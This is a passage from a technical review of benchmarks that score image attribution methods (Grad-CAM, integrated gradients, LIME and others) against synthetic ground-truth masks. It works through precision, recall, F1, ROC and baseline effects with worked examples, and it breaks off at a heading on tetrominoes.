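With an ordinary binary mask, lowering the cut-off can only add true positives. Here it can also remove them, even for a perfect map, one that equals the ground truth. Step 2 raises the feature in such a map to 1 and the body to 0.44. Once the upper cut-off falls below 0.44, the entire body moves into band 2 and becomes a false positive. This happens at 44 of the 56 settings, so the precision of a perfect map, averaged over the settings, is well below 1.

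Tjoa and Guan therefore also report each map's best precision and best recall. But they pick the two maxima separately, so there may be no single cut-off that achieves both.

The empty class also lowers the averages. It has no true positives, and Tjoa and Guan add a tiny constant to the denominators, so precision and recall are 0 even for a blank map, which would be correct. A tenth of the images therefore score 0 whatever the map looks like, so no method can average much above 0.9.

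### Low recall and negative values

False negatives are a bigger problem here than in the hand-built network, where the coarse methods found nearly everything but marked too much. Recall is low for most methods because their maps are grainy, with many unmarked pixels between the marked ones, and most trace the edge of the cell but leave its interior blank. The plain gradient on AlexNet has the highest average recall because it surrounds the cell with a broad halo of high values. Tjoa and Guan recommend it for finding the cell when false positives do not matter, and DeepLIFT or gradient × input for small features.

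Negative values account for part of the low recall. The ground truth contains none, but DeepLIFT and DeepLiftSHAP assign negative values to parts of the distinguishing features. Tjoa and Guan expect taking absolute values to raise the recall of both methods considerably. They also doubt that the negative values indicate evidence against the class, because those pixels help identify it.

Adding up the colour channels can also erase a correct mark. One rectangular cell has a border of roughly 0.8 red, 0.1 green and 0.1 blue. Guided Grad-CAM gives the green and blue channels negative values there, which is reasonable for a red border. In the sum, these values offset the positive red value, and the pixel can end up in band 0. Tjoa and Guan suspect that this step lowered guided Grad-CAM's scores.

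None of the eight methods gets much above 0.4 in precision, while mabCAM averages above 0.8 on both precision and recall. However, mabCAM is a separate small network, trained on 4,096 images and their masks to predict both the class and the three-level ground truth, so it doesn't explain the same networks as the other methods. Its score shows that a network can learn to draw these masks, but gives little evidence about which pixels the classifier's decision depends on.

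### A steep ROC curve with low precision

The false positive rate divides the number of false positives by the number of background pixels, so when the mask is small, the rate can stay low even if most marked pixels are wrong. A random map lies on the diagonal of the ROC plot, where recall equals the false positive rate. If the cell fills a tenth of the image, a map with a recall of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 0.10 is far above the diagonal, but two-thirds of its marked pixels are wrong.

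Tjoa and Guan compare curves by how steeply recall rises as the cut-offs fall, and by that standard DeconvNet is the best of the eight. They call this result misleading because DeconvNet's maps already contain many false positives at the start in all three networks. The slope doesn't reflect these early false positives because it depends only on newly marked pixels, whereas precision depends on every pixel marked so far.

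An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Tjoa and Guan do not say how much of the image the cells fill, but their AlexNet and VGG images have about 50,000 pixels. The example assumes that a cell fills 5,000 of them and ignores the bands. At the strictest cut-off, the map marks 2,000 background pixels, in a grid of artefacts, and only 100 cell pixels. A lower cut-off adds 500 background pixels and 500 cell pixels.

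| | Cell pixels | Background pixels | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 100 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
| Lower cut-off | 600 | 2,500 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.19 |

Recall rises nine times as fast as the false positive rate, so this part of the curve is very steep, but four out of five marked pixels are still false positives.

The other methods also do poorly on the ROC plot. Most of their curves lie in what Tjoa and Guan call traditionally poor regions, and the plain gradient's high recall comes with a high false positive rate. The five bands probably make the curves look worse than ordinary ones, since a cell pixel in the wrong band counts as a false positive. A second set of curves with a plain binary mask would have shown how much of the failure is due to location.

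### Mosaics of four photographs

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) use photo mosaics instead of drawing masks. Each mosaic is a 2 × 2 grid of photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. Each method is used to explain the network's score for the target class, and attribution on the two target tiles counts as correct. All tiles are the same size, so the mask fraction is 0.5 for every mosaic.

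The idea comes from *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021), by Arias-Duart, Parés and colleagues, which sets negative values to zero and computes the share of positive attribution that falls on the target tiles. This "Focus score" is soft precision under another name. Fresz and colleagues add the negative values, which gives them all four groups:

- True positive (tp): positive attribution on the target tiles.
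- False positive (fp): positive attribution on the other tiles.
- False negative (fn): negative attribution on the target tiles.
- True negative (tn): negative attribution on the other tiles.

Each group is a sum of absolute attribution values, not a count of pixels. In the example column below, the target tiles contain 6 units of positive attribution and 1 of negative, and the other tiles contain 4 of positive and 2 of negative.

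| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | tp / (tp + fp) | 0.60 |
| Recall | tp / (tp + fn) | 0.86 |
| Specificity | tn / (tn + fp) | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | (tp + tn) / (tp + fp + fn + tn) | 0.62 |
| F1 | 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn) | 0.71 |

Recall has changed its meaning more than precision has. It is now the share of the attribution on the target tiles that is positive, regardless of how much of those tiles the map covers. A map with one positive pixel on a target tile and zeros elsewhere therefore has a recall of 1, whereas a single correct pixel had a recall of 0.01 when the target was the small square. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that such a map would get misleadingly high scores.

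Four of the eight methods produce signed maps: integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and B-cos. LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, and B-cos is a modified type of network that supplies its own maps. The other four methods, LIME, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, gave only positive values in this study. Their recall would always be 1, so Fresz and colleagues report only precision for them.

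They tested two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One is ResNet50, with 50 layers, and the other is the smaller VGG11. Three sets of mosaics differ in difficulty:

- "Cars/Cats" pairs tabby cats with sports cars, which look nothing alike.
- "Mountain Dogs" pairs Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which most people would struggle to tell apart.
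- The ImageNet set has 10,000 mosaics, ten for each class, with the two other tiles chosen at random.

Precision was highest for cats and cars and lowest for the dogs, as Fresz and colleagues had expected. The low scores for the dogs do not necessarily mean that the maps are wrong, because if the network recognises both breeds by the same black, white and brown coat, a faithful map has to give positive values to all four tiles. *Focus!* argues more generally that a score of 1 is unrealistic, because the visual evidence for a class seldom appears only in pictures of that class.

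The mask also covers whole tiles, so a user can learn from the score which photograph mattered, but not which part of it. A carpet in a cat photograph counts as correct along with the cat, so a network that recognises cats by carpets could still get high precision.

### Why integrated gradients scores about 0.5

On the ImageNet mosaics, integrated gradients scores close to 0.5 on every metric except precision and F1. This holds for both networks, and the scores vary little between images. Fresz and colleagues describe its performance as mostly random and note that its positive and negative values are well balanced. Its maps look like noise, but the noise appears stronger on the relevant tiles.

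Four invented maps show why balanced signs give this result.

| Map | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive, equally strong on all tiles | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% positive, equally strong on all tiles | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Half positive, equally strong on all tiles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half positive, twice as strong on the target tiles | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

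The last map fits the pattern for integrated gradients. It contains useful information, because it is twice as strong on the correct photographs, but this changes only precision and F1. Recall and specificity are each calculated from the positive and negative values in one pair of tiles, so they stay at 0.5 if the signs are evenly mixed. Random signs would also explain the small variation between images, since they nearly balance over the roughly 200,000 pixels in each mosaic. A score of 0.5 on recall, specificity and accuracy therefore does not show that integrated gradients picks its tiles at random.

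The first three maps contain no information about the target, but their recall ranges from 0.5 to 1. This matters for a reliability test in which Fresz and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. The next table gives alpha for the four signed methods.

| Network and mosaics | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
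|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Cars/Cats | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Mountain Dogs | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| VGG11, Cars/Cats | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| VGG11, Mountain Dogs | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| VGG11, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable in most cases, and they count the higher agreement of the new scores as an advantage over precision. The dogs suggest a less favourable explanation. If a method cannot tell the target tiles from the others, its recall is the share of its attribution that is positive, and its specificity is the share that is negative. For each method, those shares probably vary little between images, so the rankings agree on nearly every image. Precision and accuracy would both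 be about 0.5 for every method, so chance would decide their rankings, and the agreement for F1 would fall in between. The alphas for ResNet50 follow this pattern closely. The alpha of 0.98 for recall may therefore mean that recall reliably measures the balance of positive and negative attribution.

### F1 and the shortage of negative values

Most signed methods in the study produce more positive than negative attribution, so F1 depends little on where the negative attribution falls. The formula omits true negatives, and false negatives are small when there is little negative attribution. Suppose a map has 8 units of positive attribution on the target tiles, 4 on the other tiles and 1 unit of negative attribution. F1 is 0.80 if the negative unit correctly lies on the other tiles and 0.76 if it lies on the target tiles.

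Fresz and colleagues therefore advise users who care about negative values to look at specificity as well. The clearest example is B-cos, which does well on precision, recall, accuracy and F1 but has a specificity close to 0 for both networks. Fresz and colleagues take this to mean that B-cos fails to place negative values correctly and is strongly biased towards positive ones.

The bias alone could produce that result. In the example with 12 positive units and 1 negative unit, specificity is only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 even when the negative unit is in the right place. A precision for negative values, tn / (tn + fn), would distinguish misplaced negative values from scarce ones, as the signed scores on the hand-built network do. Zhang and colleagues instead address the problem through the ground truth, computing F1 against separate masks for positive, negative and all contributions.

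No signed method did well on everything. For ResNet50, the best average specificity on the ImageNet mosaics was below 0.6. Fresz and colleagues still recommend LRP and KernelSHAP for these mosaics because their results were the most balanced.

### LIME on two networks

LIME has the highest average precision of the eight methods on the ImageNet mosaics for ResNet50, but it ranks fifth for VGG11, where Grad-CAM ranks first. B-cos, LRP and KernelSHAP are close behind the leader for both models.

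ResNet50 gave the target class its highest score on 63% of the mosaics, and VGG11 on only 35%. Fresz and colleagues warn that precision can be low because the saliency map is poor or because it faithfully reflects a poor network, so a drop in precision from one network to the other is hard to interpret. A change in how the methods rank is more informative, because within each ranking all the methods explain the same network, except B-cos, which needs its own weights.

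LIME's fall may be due to the format of its maps, which in this study are binary, with a few superpixels highlighted and the rest set to zero. Its precision is then high when the network relies mainly on obvious parts of the target photographs, but drops sharply when one or two of the chosen superpixels lie on the wrong tile. That would also explain why LIME's precision varied more than that of the other methods on ResNet50. KernelSHAP spreads its values over 64 square superpixels, each 56 pixels wide. Exactly 16 fit into a tile, so none can cross a border and lower the precision that way.

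### Precision at different mask fractions

A precision of 0.4 is about the best that any of the eight standard methods achieves on the cells, but it would be worse than chance on the mosaics, where a map that marks everything scores 0.5. Because the masks differ in size, comparing precision between the two datasets is almost no help in judging whether the methods work better on photographs than on cells.

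Dividing precision / (1 − precision) by q / (1 − q), where q is the fraction of the image inside the mask, removes the effect of mask size. The result is the ratio of the marking rates inside and outside the mask or, for soft precision, the ratio of the average attribution per pixel. On a mosaic where half the tiles are targets, a precision of 0.6 means a ratio of 1.5. If a mask fills a tenth of the image, a precision of 0.4 means a ratio of 6, which would give a precision of 0.86 on that mosaic. The number of target tiles also affects precision. Fresz and colleagues describe a variant by Sukrut Rao and colleagues in which each class appears at most once and a separate part of the network processes each tile, so that no other tile can influence the result. With one target among four tiles, a map three times as strong on the target as elsewhere would have a precision of 0.5. With two targets,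 it would have a precision of 0.75.

Within a single dataset, precision is easier to compare between mosaics than between cells. The mask covers the same fraction of every mosaic, so a difference in precision between two mosaics cannot come from mask size. The cells vary in shape, and a map is more likely to highlight correct pixels when the class has a large distinguishing feature.

Correcting for mask size would still not make the two studies comparable. Tjoa and Guan's five-band precision counts a cell pixel in the wrong band as a false positive, while the mosaic precision counts any positive value on the right photograph as correct. Rankings of methods may not transfer between the studies either. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert et al., 2024) compared attribution methods on several image datasets and found that results on one do not necessarily hold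 for another.

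## AttributionLab: where attribution outside the mask comes from

When a map puts attribution outside the mask, either the method is wrong or the network used those pixels. Tests on the cells and mosaics could not distinguish the two, because nobody knew what the trained networks had learned. In their 2023 preprint, Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand, as Brandt and colleagues did, but for the simpler task of counting coloured pixels. Every pixel in the mask matters equally, so most attribution outside it can be traced to a particular step in the method.

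### A network that ignored the central objects

Two networks can be equally accurate and rely on different information, so designing the data alone is not enough to determine what a network uses. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it with a network trained on two images. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge.

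The network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then showed it the central objects and the edge objects separately. It classified both images correctly from the edge objects but only one of the two from the central objects, which is no better than chance, because it had learned to ignore the central objects.

Suppose a mask covers both objects in an image, 300 pixels in the centre and 100 at the edge, but the network uses only the object at the edge. A faithful map marks only those 100 edge pixels, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.25 and its F1 0.40. A map that wrongly marks both objects has an F1 of 1. If the mask covered only the central object, the faithful map would have a precision of 0.

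With one image per class, any difference between the images is a perfect cue, so the network can classify them without learning a second cue. The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens on larger datasets.

### Counting coloured pixels

Each AttributionLab image has four patches on a dark grey background (20, 20, 20). Every patch is a triangle, square or circle of random size with its own colour, but each of its pixels has a 50% chance of taking the background colour. The correct class is the colour with the most pixels.

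The network first checks each pixel for each of the four colours. To detect a colour (R, G, B), it computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is a small circuit that outputs 1 if the channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only if all three channels match. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

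In the ground truth, pixels of the winning colour have the value 1, pixels of the other three colours −1 and background pixels 0. These values are exactly right for the counts, since every pixel adds 1 to its colour's count wherever it lies, but they are less accurate for the probabilities. Adding a pixel of a losing colour lowers the winner's probability roughly in proportion to the losing colour's own probability. A colour ten pixels behind the runner-up therefore has only about 1/22,000 of the runner-up's effect per pixel, even though pixels of both colours have the value −1 in the ground truth.

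A second version uses images of white pixels on a black background, and the network outputs the number of white pixels modulo 30. The white pixels are the mask and fill about 5% of the image.

Zhang and colleagues score the maps with soft precision, soft recall and soft F1. An F1 of 0.5 is well above the 0.09 that an all-ones map would get on the white-pixel images. But a map with a recall of 1 reaches 0.5 with a precision of only 1/3, when it puts two units of attribution outside the mask for every unit inside. A map that covers the patches evenly, without picking out the coloured pixels, has a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

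DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline back through the network. On the coloured images, it does well when the scores ignore signs, but poorly when positive and negative contributions are scored separately. It finds the right pixels but often gives them the wrong sign, and an F1 based on absolute values alone would not have shown this.

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation find most of the winning class's pixels but none of the pixels that lower its probability. Both methods usually start from the counts before the softmax, where another class's pixels have no effect on the winning class. The omission is an error only if the map should explain the probability. For methods without negative values, Zhang and colleagues set precision and recall on negative pixels to 0, whereas Brandt and colleagues' compactness score would be 1.

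### Scale and outliers

Soft precision does not depend on a map's scale, because a constant factor cancels in Σ|a·g| / Σ|a|. Soft recall grows with that factor, so the map needs a fixed scale. If M is the largest absolute value in the map and K the number of mask pixels, dividing by M gives

soft recall = Σ|a·g| / (K × M)

This is the average strength inside the mask relative to the strongest pixel anywhere in the image. A single extreme pixel can make it very low, as happens with the small square, whose mask has 100 pixels.

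| Map | Soft precision | Soft recall | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mask pixels at 1, background at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but one mask pixel at 50 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The same as the first, but one background pixel at 50 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The second map has no false positives and no missed pixels, yet its F1 is 0.06. Some penalty is fair here, since all mask pixels matter equally and the map gives one of them fifty times the weight of the others. But in a trained network, some pixels may matter fifty times as much, and a faithful map would then get a low soft recall. Hard scores with a cut-off at half the maximum have the same weakness, because only the outlier would remain marked. Capping the values before scoring, as Smilkov and colleagues do for display, solves the problem in this example if the cap is at the 99.9th percentile.

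Zhang and colleagues also normalise positive and negative values separately, dividing the positive ones by the largest and the negative ones by the size of the most negative. Using two divisors can change soft precision when it is computed on absolute values. Suppose all 100 mask pixels have the value 1 and 1,000 background pixels have −0.01. Soft precision is 100/110 = 0.91 before normalisation. Afterwards, the background pixels are all −1 and soft precision is 100/1,100 = 0.09. A method that produces a little negative noise could therefore appear to have a serious false-positive problem. Using the same divisor for both signs would avoid this.

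### A black baseline on a grey background

Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for any colour other than the four patch colours and the background. These channels connect randomly to the counting layers, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the counts. Black is an unfamiliar colour, although it looks almost the same as the dark grey background.

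Integrated gradients and occlusion both need a replacement for missing pixels, usually black. The precision of both methods rises considerably when the replacement is the true background colour instead.

For integrated gradients, the reason is that the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a grey baseline, this difference is 0 at every background pixel, so all the attribution falls on coloured pixels and the precision on absolute values must be 1. With a black baseline, it is 20 in each channel. The path from black to grey also passes through shades the network was not built to handle, where the gradients are partly random. Each background pixel may receive little attribution, but there are very many of them.

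Precision with a grey baseline would be 1 for any network, even one with random weights, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The same applies to the white-pixel images, whose background is black. Integrated gradients has near-perfect precision and recall on nearly all of these images, but only the recall depends on what the network computes.

It is also debatable whether the black baseline produces errors. Integrated gradients explains the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Turning a grey background pixel black changes this network's output, so giving that pixel some credit is reasonable. The mask instead marks which pixels matter compared with a plain grey image. Photographs usually have no obvious true background, and Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a suitable baseline for each image, perhaps with a generative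 model.

Occlusion is still imperfect even with the right colour. It covers windows of 5 × 5 pixels, which can reach four pixels past the edge of a patch. Inside the patch, each window also includes background-coloured pixels, which share the attribution with the coloured pixels around them.

### Enlarged grids, segments and fixed areas

Grad-CAM loses precision when software enlarges its small grid to the size of the image. The last convolutional layer of a standard network often gives a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 image (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). Each cell then covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. If the relevant object is a square of 20 × 20 = 400 pixels, a cell that covers the whole object also includes 624 irrelevant pixels.

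| Enlarged map | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full cell containing the object | 0.39 | 1 | 0.56 |
| One cell centred on the object, fading into its neighbours | 0.28 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Four full cells, with the object across their shared corner | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |

The middle row uses soft scores and bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge a map smoothly. Only the first map has an F1 above 0.5. An object of this size at a random position fits inside one cell about one time in five. If half of the object's pixels had the background colour, as in AttributionLab, the best precision would fall from 0.39 to 0.20. None of these results depends on whether Grad-CAM explains the network correctly.

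LIME's false positives depend on how it divides the image into segments, since all pixels in a segment get the same value. Zhang and colleagues found that scores differed noticeably between two common segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb. The Segment Anything Model, a large neural network that outlines objects, did much better than either. Even if the segments matched the patches exactly, precision would be only about 0.5, because half the pixels in each patch contribute nothing.

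Better segments do not necessarily make LIME more faithful on photographs. The Segment Anything Model draws outlines that look right to people, so the maps look cleaner and score better against object masks even if the classifier uses only part of the object. Zhang and colleagues saw cleaner maps on two ImageNet classifiers but had no ground truth for checking those maps.

Extremal perturbations searches for the region that best preserves the network's output when the rest of the image is blurred. The user sets the size of the region in advance, and Zhang and colleagues chose 10% of the image. If a binary map has to cover a share A of the image and the mask covers a smaller share q, then

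precision ≤ q / A

On the white-pixel images, q is about 0.05, so precision could not exceed 0.5 no matter where the region was. A smaller region would allow higher precision but might miss some of the mask. To choose the right size, the user would need to know how many pixels matter, which is part of what the map is supposed to show.

### Masks with a margin

Blurring or widening the ground-truth mask before scoring penalizes coarse methods less. It separates highlighting the wrong place from highlighting the right place too broadly, which F1 mixes together. This is fair when testing whether a method finds the right object, but not when testing which pixels the network used, because the wider mask counts pixels that had no effect as correct. If only the coarse methods get a blurred mask, their scores are also no longer comparable with those of the fine-grained ones. Scoring every method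 against both masks would avoid that.

*XAI-Units* widens the mask with a three-pixel contour around each shape and uses the same mask for all methods. The contour enlarges the mask of the 20 × 20 square from 400 to 676 pixels, which raises the precision of the full Grad-CAM cell from 0.39 to 0.66. The mask of a 100 × 100 square would grow by only 12%, so a fixed margin favors small objects most.

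The image tests in *XAI-Units* use a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), each trained five times from different random starting weights. The images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced set, every object appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced set, certain objects appear more often on certain backgrounds, so the background helps predict the class. The table gives soft precision.

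| Method | CNN, balanced | CNN, imbalanced | ViT, balanced | ViT, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient × input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

For the CNN, precision falls from about 0.95 to about 0.5, although the methods and the kind of mask are the same. This is most likely because the networks learned to use the background, which makes much of the attribution there correct. The results for the imbalanced CNNs also vary widely, with standard deviations above 0.2, compared with 0.05 or less for the balanced ones. This may be the Rashomon effect again, with some training runs producing networks that rely on the background much more than others.

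Even on balanced images, about 30% of the vision transformer's attribution falls outside the mask, and the cause is harder to identify. *XAI-Units* suggests that transformers, which can draw on any part of the image from the first layer, may not learn to concentrate on nearby pixels as CNNs do. In that case the network causes the low precision, but the three methods may also work less well on transformers. A hand-built transformer would help distinguish between these explanations.

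### F1 compared with insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion tests need no mask, so researchers can use them on any network. To see whether such tests agree with the ground truth, Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1 and by insertion, deletion and sensitivity-n. Sensitivity-n repeatedly replaces n random pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with the total attribution of those pixels.

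They did this once for the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours and once without that effect. The next table gives the Spearman rank correlations with F1 that they report, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It also gives the correlations calculated from the ranks they list, which are quite different.

| Test | With the effect: reported | With the effect: from the ranks | Without it: reported | Without it: from the ranks |
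|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Both sets of numbers support the main conclusion that agreement is worse when the network reacts to unfamiliar colours. The tests replace pixels with black, which disturbs the counts, so a large change in output may mean only that the image is unlike those the network was trained on. But sensitivity-n agrees best with F1 according to the reported numbers, and worst according to the ranks on the undisturbed network. With only eight methods, a correlation has to be above about 0.74 to be clearly different from zero, and only one in each set is, so this experiment is too weak a basis for choosing between the three tests.

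The ranks reveal another problem (1 is best).

| Method | F1, with the effect | Deletion, with the effect | F1, without it | Deletion, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Information bottleneck | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
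| Grad-CAM | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

(Information bottleneck attribution adds noise to a hidden layer and finds out which parts the network can do without.)

The deletion ranking is the same with and without the effect, so its correlation with F1 changes only because the F1 ranking does. But the two F1 rankings use different masks. Zhang and colleagues scored positive attribution against the winning colour when the effect was present, and absolute attribution against all coloured pixels when it was absent. The information bottleneck, which gives no negative values, drops from second to last in the F1 ranking, probably in large part because the second mask includes pixels it cannot mark. The experiment therefore changes the masks along with the effect, and some of the improved agreement may come from the masks.

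Integrated gradients ranks first on deletion but seventh on F1 with the effect. Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, so a few extreme values do not affect it, but they can greatly lower soft recall. Deletion also measures how the model's output changes when pixels turn black, which is the same change that integrated gradients explains when its baseline is black. Neither ranking alone shows how faithful the integrated gradients maps are.

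On the white-pixel images, the three correlations with F1 are 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. The network's output is a remainder, which can stay the same after several white pixels have disappeared, so Zhang and colleagues changed the tests to replace one pixel at a time and count how often the output changed. The output changes exactly when the replaced pixel is white, so the modified insertion and deletion tests measure how early a map ranks the mask pixels. F1 is based on the same mask, so their agreement with it is expected, and the correlations are less reassuring than they seem.

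### Networks that compute with their maps

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, obtain a known ground truth differently. Their PiNets produce a map with one coefficient per pixel, then multiply each coefficient by the pixel's value and add up the results. The network's output is this sum, shifted and rescaled. Because the map is part of the computation, it doesn't have to be estimated by a separate attribution method, which could introduce errors.

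A test of PiNets used synthetic images with up to four shapes, where the task was to detect whether there was a triangle. In one version, the decoder, which draws the map, was too simple to handle spatial patterns. This version classified the images accurately, but its maps matched the triangles hardly better than chance. The maps' coefficients do add up to the prediction, and a mask of the triangles still counts most of them as false positives. But each coefficient can depend on the entire image. A pixel may have a high coefficient because the network detected a triangle somewhere else, so even these maps do not show where the evidence came from.

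To grade the maps, Lobet and Chiaromonte multiply soft recall by soft specificity, the share of the background that the map leaves unmarked. This "detection score" is 0 for both the blank map and the all-ones map, and no constant map scores above 0.25. But like the ROC curve, it penalizes false positives only lightly when the mask is small. A map that marks the whole 10 × 10 square and 10% of the background has a detection score of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which they count as high quality, but its precision is 0.09 and its F1 is 0.17.

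On the graded maps, PiNets with a suitable decoder scored considerably higher than Grad-CAM on an ordinary CNN. When Lobet and Chiaromonte used the test masks to choose the best cut-off for each, the standard PiNets lost their advantage, though some improved versions kept one. Grad-CAM's problem was therefore largely faint attribution that a good cut-off removes. Without masks, a user would have to guess that cut-off, and the range of cut-offs that gives a detection score of 0.9 or more is much narrower for Grad-CAM than for PiNets.

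The prediction task may also affect how diffuse a network's map is. In a second experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to estimate the flooded area in satellite images, with only the number of flooded pixels per image as the label. Its maps were sharper than those for the triangles. They had a soft IoU of 0.256 with hand-drawn flood outlines, against 0.332 for a similar network trained on the outlines. A blurry map is enough to detect whether a triangle is present, but an accurate area is hard to compute from a map that spills over the edges.

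### Testing the tests on synthetic masks

Domeniconi and colleagues use synthetic masks to test which mask-free scores are reliable. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background does not help predict the class. They ran ten attribution methods on four trained networks and measured how well each mask-free score correlated with the cosine similarity between map and mask.

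Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. An all-ones map leaves the image unchanged, so it gets the best possible score, and extra false positives rarely worsen the score. A map with 0.5 at almost every pixel also scored about as well as real methods on ordinary photographs.

ROAD, a newer test, removes the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in another, and fills the gaps from their surroundings instead of with black. It gave such trivial maps low scores. But it uses only the order of the pixels, so it cannot detect that a map is diffuse if the ranking is right. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a map, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. The eighth root turns a faint background of 0.1 into 0.75, and on the small square it would lower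 soft precision from 0.09 to 0.01.

Their own score, ARCC, combines ROAD with a penalty for the total amount of attribution and a check that the map stays similar when the method is given only the highlighted parts of the image. It fell from 0.83 to 0.63 in the same example, and it had the highest correlation with cosine similarity on the synthetic shapes. That correlation may be partly due to using cosine similarity as the reference, since it also falls when a map is diffuse. On FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-generated birds, the reference was a score based on removing body parts, and ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

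Domeniconi and colleagues argue that the networks must use the shapes because they reach about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on two training images, but it does not show that the networks use every pixel of a shape. A network may recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then have low recall. Attribution on the background is a safer sign of error than low recall, although a network can also use uninformative pixels to cancel noise in other pixels.

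Most benchmarks with synthetic ground truth rest on a similar assumption. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen such benchmarks for images. In twelve, the ground truth is the element the model has to recognise, and only FunnyBirds determines importance by removing parts and measuring the effect. Twelve use binary masks, and thirteen measure spatial overlap in some form. Despite these similarities, the best attribution method differs from one benchmark to another.

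## XAI-TRIS: false positives that the model needs

A model can rely on an input that carries no information about the label, because that input helps it cancel noise in another one. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the idea with two inputs. The label z is either 1 or −1, and

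x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only the sign of x₁ is right 84% of the time, and a model that uses only x₂ does no better than chance. But a model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly and is always right, so the best model needs x₂.

The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), so both inputs get attributions of equal magnitude. x₂ counts as a false positive if the mask includes only inputs linked to the label, which here means x₁, but not if the mask includes every input the model uses.

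| Map | Precision, label-based | F1, label-based | Precision, model-based | F1, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. A patch of background in a photograph could likewise help a network by showing how bright the scene is.

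A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative input. In a more general version of the example, both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Wilming and colleagues show that the weights of the best linear model then have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If s₁ is four times s₂ and c is 0.5, the suppressor gets twice the weight of x₁. The plain gradient shows these weights exactly, yet its soft precision against the label-based mask is only 1/3.

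### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

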